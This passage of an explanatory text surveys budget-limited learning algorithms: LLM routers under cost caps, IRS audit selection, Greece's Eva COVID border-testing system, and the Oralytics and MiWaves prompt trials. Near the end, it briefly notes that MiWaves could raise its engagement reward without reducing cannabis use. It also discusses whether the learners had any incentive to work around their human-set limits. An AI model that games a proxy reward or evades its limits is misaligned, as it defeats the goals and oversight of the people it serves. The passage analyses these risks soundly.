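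The imaginary budgets helped only when money was very tight. With a budget of 1,500, they lowered the share of conversations that ran out of money from 83.3% to 79.4%, but with a budget of 5,000, they raised it from 18.5% to 24.3%.

### Rare, very long answers

The cost of an answer depends on its length, which is known only afterwards. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, study how to solve as many tasks as possible with a fixed budget and a known number of tasks. Service stops after the first answer that brings total spending to or above the budget. That answer still counts, unlike in the standard knapsack model.

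An example of theirs shows why average cost is a poor guide. A steady model solves 75% of tasks and always costs 4. An erratic model solves every task and usually costs 1, but one call in five costs 9. The budget is 7.5, so a single long answer ends service. The erratic model is both better and cheaper on average, with a mean cost of 2.6, so any router that subtracts a price times the mean cost will choose it. The table gives the expected number of tasks solved:

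| Tasks left | Erratic model throughout | Steady model once, then erratic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| 6 | 3.69 | 3.70 |
| 7 | 3.95 | 3.70 |

With two tasks left, only one later task is at risk. With three, starting with the erratic model carries a 20% risk of losing the other two tasks, which are worth 1.8, so the expected loss is 0.36, compared with a loss of only 0.25 from starting with the steady model. With seven, starting with the steady model uses so much of the budget that only four more calls are possible, leaving two tasks unserved.

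The router that Qin and colleagues propose, ADP-HT, therefore charges each model for a long answer instead of an average one. It divides answer lengths into a few ranges, usually four, and uses past calls to estimate the chance that the next answer will run past each boundary. It then takes the shortest boundary that the answer is unlikely to pass, allowing a 10% chance on mathematics problems and 24% on science questions. The model's score is

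optimistic chance of success − λ · (cost of an answer of that length / the task's share of the remaining budget)

and λ rises after expensive calls. If an answer is wrong, the router can try again, up to four calls in all, but it demands a higher score for each new attempt.

Four ranges worked about as well as any other number. Actual costs stayed within the predicted bound in 98.8% of calls on mathematics and 87.6% on science. With 32 ranges, the science figure fell to 71.5%, below the 76% target.

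Qin and colleagues compared ADP-HT with other methods, including a version of ParetoBandit adapted to a fixed number of tasks. With a budget of $0.025, ADP-HT solved an average of 216 of 400 mathematics problems, compared with 101 for the best alternative and 80 for ParetoBandit. On science questions, it solved 85 of 358, compared with 30 for the best alternative and 27 for ParetoBandit. With the largest budgets, its lead over the best budget-aware alternative shrank to 3 mathematics problems and 5 science questions. These tests used live calls to the models, so chance differences between answers affected the results. The budgets also exclude the cost of a warm-up on a fifth of the tasks.

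The cleanest evidence about long answers comes from RouterBench, a public set of 36,497 prompts with stored answers from 11 models. In a test that used only these recorded answers, ADP-HT scored highest at 10 of 14 budgets, including the eight smallest. Qin and colleagues then replaced its cautious cost estimate with a prediction of average length and left the rest unchanged. With a $5 budget, the cautious version scored 15,989 and served all 29,199 test prompts, while the other scored 14,774 and ran out of money after about 27,560 prompts on average. With $40, both served every prompt, and the version that predicted average length scored slightly higher.

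A comparison with OpenRouter's commercial AutoRouter uses both recorded and live runs. AutoRouter does not adjust to the budget, so Qin and colleagues ran it once over all 844 programming problems and cut off the record where each budget would have run out. ADP-HT does adjust, so it needed a new live run for each budget. With $0.81, ADP-HT solved 682 problems and AutoRouter's cost-saving mode solved 372. In its complete run, the cost-saving mode solved 732 problems for $1.62, more than ADP-HT solved at any budget. Technical failures affected up to 137 of ADP-HT's calls in the runs with larger budgets, so those results are hard to interpret.

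SeqRoute and ADP-HT also treat leftover money differently. SeqRoute's training penalises running out of money, which encourages cautious spending, whereas ADP-HT counts only solved tasks, so any unspent money is wasted. With a $0.30 budget for science questions, ParetoBandit solved 235 and had about $0.04 left, while ADP-HT spent nearly everything and solved 242.

### Choosing whom to audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits tax returns that look suspicious to recover money. It also audits about 15,000 returns a year, chosen at random within categories, to estimate how much tax people underpay overall. These random audits recover less and burden many people who have done nothing wrong. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

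Their records cover random audits from 2006 to 2014. The IRS had audited everyone in the sample, so the researchers could look up how much any selection of returns would have recovered. Each return is an option, described by 500 items, and the reward is the extra tax found. Each year, an algorithm picked 600 returns from more than 10,000. Results arrived a year late, roughly as in practice, so the selections for the first two years were random. Henderson and colleagues repeated the test on 20 random subsamples.

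Greedy selection audits the 600 returns with the highest predicted underpayment. Optimistic selection adds a bonus where the prediction is uncertain. Henderson and colleagues propose a third method, Adaptive Bin Sampling:

1. Predict the underpayment on every return.
2. Convert the predictions into risk scores with an adjustable curve. A flat curve makes the scores nearly equal, while a steep one gives the riskiest returns much higher scores.
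3. Group returns with similar scores into bins.
4. Pick a bin with probability proportional to its average score, then pick a return at random from that bin. Repeat until the audits run out.

The method can also reserve some audits for the highest predictions and give every bin a minimum probability, which works like the probability floors described earlier.

Because every return has a known chance of selection, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator can correct for the focus on risky returns. It uses the same idea as inverse-propensity weighting:

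estimated average = (1/N) · Σ (underpayment on return i / chance of auditing return i)

where the sum covers the audited returns and N is the number of all returns. (The study also applies survey weights, left out here.)

Suppose 900 low-risk returns each underpay by $100 and 100 high-risk returns each underpay by $5,000, so the true average is $590. An agency audits 20 low-risk and 40 high-risk returns. It recovers $202,000, compared with an expected $35,400 from 60 random audits, but the average underpayment in its audits is about $3,370, far above the true average. To correct this, the estimator divides each result by the fraction of its group that was audited, 20/900 for low-risk returns and 40/100 for high-risk ones. The low-risk group then contributes $90,000 and the high-risk group $500,000, and dividing the sum by 1,000 returns gives $590.

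If the agency used all 60 audits on high-risk returns, it would recover $300,000 but have no data on the other group. The estimator would give $500, for the same reason that the clinic's filtered records undervalue A.

The correction makes the estimate noisy. Each low-risk audit stands for 45 returns, so a single audit that found a $10,000 underpayment would raise the estimated average by about $450.

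The main results were:

| Selection | Tax recovered | Bias of estimate | Standard deviation | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4M | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Greedy with some random audits | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
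| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less noise | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

All the methods except random selection recovered similar amounts, with overlapping confidence intervals. Adaptive Bin Sampling therefore lost little or no revenue, and it removed nearly all the bias. It also audited fewer compliant taxpayers than random selection did. About 226 of its 600 audits each year found less than $200, compared with about 319 under random selection.

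An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one run. Combining bias and standard deviation gives a typical error of about 25% for the less noisy version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, compared with 19% for greedy selection and 10% for greedy selection with some random audits. The greedy methods are less noisy because they estimate the average with a predictive model that reuses earlier years' data, while Adaptive Bin Sampling uses only the current year's audits. Henderson and colleagues still consider the biased estimates unacceptable for many public uses. Averaging over several years would reduce the noise but not a persistent bias, and the predictive model doesn't guarantee how large that bias is.

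Greedy selection recovered the most even though it never explores on purpose. Tax returns vary so much, and the predictions are so imprecise, that it audited many different kinds of return. Optimistic selection picked people with higher incomes, whose underpayments are harder to predict, but recovered no more from them. Its bonus is meant to favour options that more data would clarify, but here it could not distinguish a lack of data from underpayments that are inherently unpredictable.

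The replay was possible only because the IRS had already thoroughly audited a random sample of returns. The records contain only the underpayments that auditors found, and may miss a good deal of evasion by the richest taxpayers. Replay also cannot show how people would respond to a new policy. If taxpayers realised that the IRS seldom audited certain kinds of return, they might underpay more on them, and a test on returns from 2006 to 2014 would not reveal this.

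## Field deployments: border testing and health prompts

Researchers have deployed learners with explicit limits at Greece's borders and in a dental health trial in Los Angeles. Unlike replay, these deployments include people's reactions to the learner's choices.

### Choosing which travellers to test

In the summer of 2020, Greece wanted to admit tourists but could not test all of them for COVID-19. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva chose which arriving travellers to test at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Eva's designers Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes the system. Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and one member's age and gender. In August and September, Eva processed about 42,000 forms a day, and Greece tested about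 17% of arriving households.

In bandit terms, each type of traveller is an option, each test is a pick, and the reward is 1 if the test finds an infection. The public health secretariat set a daily budget of tests for each port. Every pick used exactly one test, so Eva did not need to estimate how much of the budget a pick would use.

Infections were rare, at about 2 in every 1,000 travellers tested, and the rates could change quickly, so Eva used only the latest 14 days of results. With so few infections, the raw share of positive tests was very unreliable. On 1 September, it had a larger average squared error across countries than simply assuming that nobody was infected. Eva therefore pulled each estimate towards the average for similar countries:

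estimated rate = (α + positives) / (α + β + tests)

The numbers α and β come from the results for all countries under the same travel rules, and they have the same effect as adding α positives and β negatives to each country's results. Suppose α is 1 and β is 499. A country with 1 positive in 20 tests has a raw rate of 5% but an estimated rate of 0.38%. A country with 25 positives in 5,000 tests has a raw rate of 0.5% and an estimated rate of 0.47%, which stays close to the raw rate because the country has enough data of its own.

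A national average can hide a local outbreak, so a weekly regression identified regions with clearly higher rates than the rest of their country, and Eva then treated these regions as separate types. The regression never identified an age group or gender this way, probably because one person filled in the form for the whole household.

### A bonus for uncertainty

If Eva had tested only the types with the highest estimates, it would soon have had no recent data on the others and could have missed a new outbreak. It therefore ranked types by an "optimistic Gittins index", which is the value λ that solves

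λ = (1 − γ)·m + γ·E[max(θ, λ)]

Here m is the estimated infection rate, θ is the unknown true rate, and γ is the weight on future tests. The index compares the uncertain type of traveller with a second type whose infection rate is known exactly. It is the known rate at which testing the second type forever would be as good as testing the uncertain type once, learning its true rate, and then staying with whichever type has the higher rate. The more uncertain the rate, the greater the chance that it is well above the estimate, so the higher the index.

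For example, when γ is 0.9, three types with the same estimated rate of 2 per 1,000 have different indices. Here α and β include each type's own results.

| α | β | Estimated rate per 1,000 | Index per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 998 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1,996 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Bastani and colleagues preferred this index to UCB or Thompson sampling partly because it gave officials a single risk score for each type of traveller. This made it easier to explain why Eva gave tests to travellers with moderate risk estimates.

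Results took up to 48 hours, and Eva had to allocate about 5,300 tests at the start of each day. With no new results during the day, the type with the highest index would have kept receiving tests. Eva avoided this by treating each pending test as if the expected result had already come back, adding m to α and 1 − m to β. This leaves the estimated rate unchanged but reduces the uncertainty. With 500 tests pending for the type in the first row, α is 2 and β is 998, so the index falls from 4.2 to 3.5.

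To allow for sudden changes, Eva also multiplied α and β by a factor, typically between 0.1 and 0.5, at the start of each day. A factor of 0.5 would turn the second row back into the first. The team tuned the factor so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests every two weeks. This minimum works much like a probability floor. The team considered 500 tests roughly enough to tell a rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%, although they would find only 2.5 infections on average at the higher rate and 0.5 at the lower.

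### Sharing tests between ports

With the indices calculated, Eva assigned the day's tests one at a time:

1. Take the type with the highest index among those that can still be tested.
2. Among the ports where untested travellers of this type arrive, use the one with the most tests left.
3. Update the type's index as if the expected result had come back.
4. Repeat until the tests or the travellers run out.

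Step 2 saves tests at small ports. Travellers from Germany arrived at many ports, but those from North Macedonia arrived at only a few. Suppose Germany has the highest index, a large airport has 300 tests left and a land crossing has 20. Eva assigns tests to travellers from Germany at the airport and keeps the crossing's 20 tests for travellers from countries whose arrivals all come through that crossing.

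This rule does not guarantee the best allocation, which would require solving a large integer program. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* that speed mattered more, because the whole calculation had to finish within five minutes. The port budgets also produced some odd allocations. On one typical day, the lowest-risk type received many tests because its travellers arrived at a port with unusually large capacity.

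After a surge in mid-August, about 40% of tests went to travellers who were not among the highest-risk arrivals by Eva's estimates. The average estimated infection rate among those tested was about 20% lower than if all tests had gone to the highest-risk arrivals. Exploration therefore reduced the number of infections found on the day by roughly the same proportion, though the port budgets may account for part of the reduction.

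### How many more infections Eva found

The table shows how many infections other rules would have found for every 100 that Eva found, according to Bastani and colleagues. The last three rules test travellers in proportion to a public statistic for their country of origin.

| Rule | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54 | 73 |
| Cases per head | 69 | 92 |
| Deaths per head | 73 | 89 |
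| Share of tests positive | 80 | 87 |

In the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infections as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as the rules based on public statistics. In October, the ratios fell to 1.36 against random testing and 1.09 to 1.15 against the public-statistics rules. The October estimates for those rules have standard errors of 10 to 12 points, so Eva's advantage over them that month could be due to chance.

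Tests were less scarce in October, when Greece tested about 31% of arrivals, up from 18% in the peak season. The choice of whom to test matters less when more people can be tested, and if everyone could be tested, every rule would find the same infections.

The estimates use inverse-propensity weighting, as in the earlier discussion of filtered records. Suppose 100,000 travellers arrive, of whom 10,000 come from a high-risk region with an infection rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of 0.1%. With 18,000 tests, Eva tests 9,000 people from each group and finds 90 infections in the first and 9 in the second. Random testing would have tested 18% of each group, while Eva tested 90% of the first and 10% of the second. The estimate for random testing is therefore

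90 · (0.18 / 0.90) + 9 · (0.18 / 0.10) = 18 + 16.2 = 34.2

Eva found 99 infections, 2.9 times as many as random testing. With 36,000 tests, it could have tested the whole high-risk group and 26,000 other people, and found 126 infections. Random testing would have found about 68 with the same number of tests, so the ratio would have dropped to 1.8.

This method needs no model of how infections spread, but it requires that Eva tested some travellers of every type and picked them at random within each type. Eva's allocation largely met both conditions. Border agents tested only 0.6% of arrivals at their own discretion, and the analysis excludes those travellers. It also excludes the most extreme weights, both for Eva and for the other rules.

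The number of arrivals is a weaker point, because many people filled in the form but never travelled, and Greece did not record how many of each type came. Bastani and colleagues estimated these numbers from the share of selected travellers who turned up for their test. The estimates would be wrong if people who knew they had been selected were more likely to stay at home.

Comparing Eva with rules based on public statistics is the better test of learning from border results, because those rules also need the travel forms. Better use of public data would probably not have closed the gap. Models trained on case, death and testing figures were hardly better than chance at predicting which countries Eva would estimate to have a rate above 0.5%. Travellers differ from the general population (for example, Germans who came to Greece were younger than Germans as a whole), and public case counts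 typically lagged infections among travellers by about nine days.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the uncertainty bonus. That would require comparing Eva with a version that always tested the travellers with the highest estimates. Such a version would have collected different data and so selected different travellers later, an effect that simple reweighting does not capture.

### A rule that changed who travelled

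Greece also used Eva's estimates to decide which countries' travellers needed a negative PCR test before they arrived. Officials made these decisions themselves, and usually began discussing a country when its estimated rate reached about 0.5%. Ten countries were on this "grey list" at some point that summer.

One week after a country joined the list, arrivals from it were about 39% lower than they would otherwise have been, and the infection rate among those who came was about 44% lower. Together, these figures imply that infected arrivals fell by about two-thirds. Bastani and colleagues also estimated that, in the peak season, listing countries based on Eva's data instead of waiting nine days for public statistics to catch up kept out a number of infected travellers equal to 6.7% of those Eva caught. These estimates depend on a model of what would have happened without the rule, so they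 are less secure than the comparison with random testing.

The rule also changed which travelers the later data covered. Greece still got data on grey-listed countries, whereas the clinic's filter cuts off data on A, but only from people who were willing to get a test, could afford one and had tested negative. Their infection rate did not show how many infected people would arrive if Greece dropped the requirement. Eva therefore estimated α and β separately for grey-listed countries, and when several joined the list on the same day in mid-August, it temporarily used many more tests to learn about them. Only one of the ten, the Netherlands, came off the list before Eva stopped running.

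### Deciding when to send a reminder

Oralytics, a phone app for people at risk of dental disease, used a learning algorithm to decide when to send prompts encouraging them to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient took part for 70 days, and the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt every morning and evening, making 140 decisions per patient. An electric toothbrush recorded how well they brushed.

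The reward was a measure of brushing quality minus a penalty for prompts that might make later ones less effective. One part of the penalty applied to people who were already brushing well and had recently received many prompts. Another applied to anyone whose recent prompts exceeded a set level. The penalty is a soft limit with a fixed weight, unlike the shadow prices described earlier, which are learned.

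The learner estimated how much a prompt would help, given the time of day, the person's recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether they had opened the app the day before. It pooled everyone's data and updated its estimates every Sunday. To choose, it used a smoother version of Thompson sampling:

probability of a prompt = E[ρ(x)], where ρ(x) = L_min + (L_max − L_min) / (1 + c·e^(−bx))^k

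Here x is the uncertain benefit of a prompt, and the average is over its possible values. L_min and L_max are the lowest and highest permitted probabilities, and b, c and k set the shape of the curve.

MiWaves, a trial with 122 young adults who used cannabis, ran from March to May 2024 with a simpler version in which k is 1. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists bounds of 0.2 and 0.8, c = 5 and b of about 21. With no uncertainty about a prompt's effect, the probability of sending it is 0.2 + 0.6/6 = 0.3 if the effect is zero, 0.57 if the benefit is 0.1 on the trial's reward scale of 0 to 3, and 0.76 if the benefit is 0.2.

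The smooth curve makes the probabilities more repeatable. If prompts have no effect, Thompson sampling might end up with a high probability in one run of the trial and a low one in the next, depending on random noise. With the smooth rule, the probability settles near 0.3 as data accumulate.

### How tight the bounds were

The bounds are probability floors. *reBandit* (2024), a paper on the MiWaves algorithm, says that its bounds of 0.2 and 0.8 are meant to support later analysis of the data. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used 0.1 and 0.9 in simulations before the Oralytics trial. The more recent design for ADAPT, a trial of activity suggestions, also uses 0.1 and 0.9. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial as planned for fall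 2026.

| Trial | Bounds | Decisions per person | Expected prompts, lowest to highest | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics (simulations) | 0.1–0.9 | 140 | 14–126 | 10 |
| MiWaves | 0.2–0.8 | 60 | 12–48 | 5 |
| ADAPT (planned) | 0.1–0.9 | 432 | 48–384 | 10 |

The last column gives the largest inverse-propensity weight that one record can get when researchers evaluate a policy of always or never sending a prompt. The tighter MiWaves bounds halve this weight, but they also mean that even someone for whom prompts are useless would be expected to receive 12 of them in 30 days. The ADAPT figures include a first week in which every probability is 0.5.

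People in ADAPT can also switch suggestions off for a while, which sets the probability of a suggestion to zero. The floor on that probability applies only when suggestions are on, as recommended earlier for the clinic's filter.

Oralytics had separate thresholds for too many and too few prompts, because bounds on the probability of sending a prompt do not limit how many a person gets. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024), staff checked the counts every day and contacted the engineers if a count was out of range. The software also sent an automatic alert. By spring 2024, the learner had caused no fault of this severity.

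### When the software failed

Every morning, Oralytics scheduled each participant's prompts for the next 70 days. It used current information about the participant for the first day. For the rest of the first two weeks, it reused the latest brushing data and assumed that the participant had not opened the app. After that, it scheduled each prompt with probability 0.5. The phone downloaded the new schedule whenever the participant opened the app.

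This gave the trial three fallback rules. Trella and colleagues list the dates on which faults triggered each one and the number of people affected, which add up as follows:

| Fault | Fallback | Participant-days |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's server was down | Keep using the last schedule | 94 |
| The software could not build a schedule | Send each prompt with probability 0.5 | 7 |
| Data were missing or malformed | Store them, but do not learn from them | 8 |

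Together, these come to about 2% of the roughly 5,500 participant-days in the trial. The advance schedules covered most of them, because the two server failures affected 23 and 24 people for two days each.

A fallback probability of 0.5 is good for research because it produces equal amounts of data on both options, but it isn't cautious. On average, participants received a prompt at only 34% of decisions, so someone who stopped opening the app would eventually get more prompts than the typical participant. That hardly matters for toothbrushing, but in the clinic the equivalent rule would give A, B and C to a third of patients each. The average harm rate would be 0.043, which meets an average limit of 0.05, but the clinic's fallback should be a known-safe option because a third of patients would otherwise receive the forbidden treatment.

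These rules did not catch every fault. The learner was working properly, but another part of the system once did not wait long enough for the schedules and sent blank ones to some phones. Staff noticed on a dashboard that few people had prompts. The engineers fixed the fault the next business day and recorded which decisions it had affected. Without that record, later analysis would have used the learner's intended probabilities for people who had no chance of a prompt. A separate fault saved the data of 7 participants incorrectly, which left 72 for analysis.

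### Whether Oralytics learned anything

By the end of the trial, the learner's estimates suggested that prompts helped in some situations and not in others, but noise alone can produce such a pattern. To check, Trella and colleagues built a simulated version of each participant from the trial data. For each of 16 situations, they changed the simulation so that prompts had no benefit in that situation, reran the whole trial 500 times, and compared the learner's estimates in the reruns with those from the real trial.

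In some situations, the real estimates moved well away from the simulated ones:

- In the evening, for people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before, the learner had found that prompts helped.
- In the morning, for people who had been brushing almost ideally, had received more prompts and had opened the app, it had found that they did not.

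In a third case, people with poor brushing in the morning, the real estimates also seemed to show a growing benefit, but simulations without any benefit produced much the same pattern, so the apparent learning was probably chance. With 16 comparisons, about one would look significant at the 5% level even if the learner had learned nothing. The evidence that it learned something is therefore stronger than the evidence that it learned in any particular situation.

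Pooling everyone's data made little difference. In the simulations, it gave an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 when the learner treated each person separately. Neither analysis shows that the learner improved people's brushing more than deciding each prompt by coin toss would have, because no group in the trial received prompts that way.

The timing of the prompts also limited what the learner could find. It chose whether to send a prompt, but the time was set in advance from the usual brushing times that participants gave at the start. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found that in 48% of the half-days with both a prompt and brushing, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. A late prompt cannot improve that session, so the learner was estimating an average effect across prompts that could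 help and prompts that came too late.

Gullapalli and colleagues therefore developed a method that predicts each person's brushing time from earlier days. On the recorded data, the share of brushing sessions that fell within three hours after the scheduled prompt time rose from 43% to 54%. The second phase of Oralytics, a randomised controlled trial, uses this method. The trial was due to start in spring 2025 and was still under way in July 2026. Preliminary results supported the earlier tests of timing, but final results on health were not yet available.

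MiWaves aimed to reduce cannabis use, but its reward was engagement with the app, on the assumption that people who engaged more would use less cannabis. If that assumption is wrong, the algorithm could increase its reward without reducing cannabis use, even if its bounds work well.

### Limits that people set in advance

Neither Eva nor Oralytics had to learn which options were dangerous. A border test posed little risk to the traveller, and the worst effect of an unwanted prompt was probably annoyance. People also set the limits, so the learners did not need the cautious exploration that makes proofs about unknown harm rates so difficult.

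No one tested whether the learners worked around their limits, but the designs suggest they had little incentive to do so. Eva stopped allocating tests to a port once that port's tests had run out, and it calculated its index from test results alone, so it did not learn from being refused a test. The Oralytics learner estimated the benefit of each prompt, and its reward did not include the staff's alarms about prompt counts.

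For riskier decisions, Trella and colleagues point to a safeguard outside the learning algorithm. When an action could have side effects, as a drug can, the trial limits the available options based on the participant's current condition. Researchers settle these ethical questions before they develop the algorithm.
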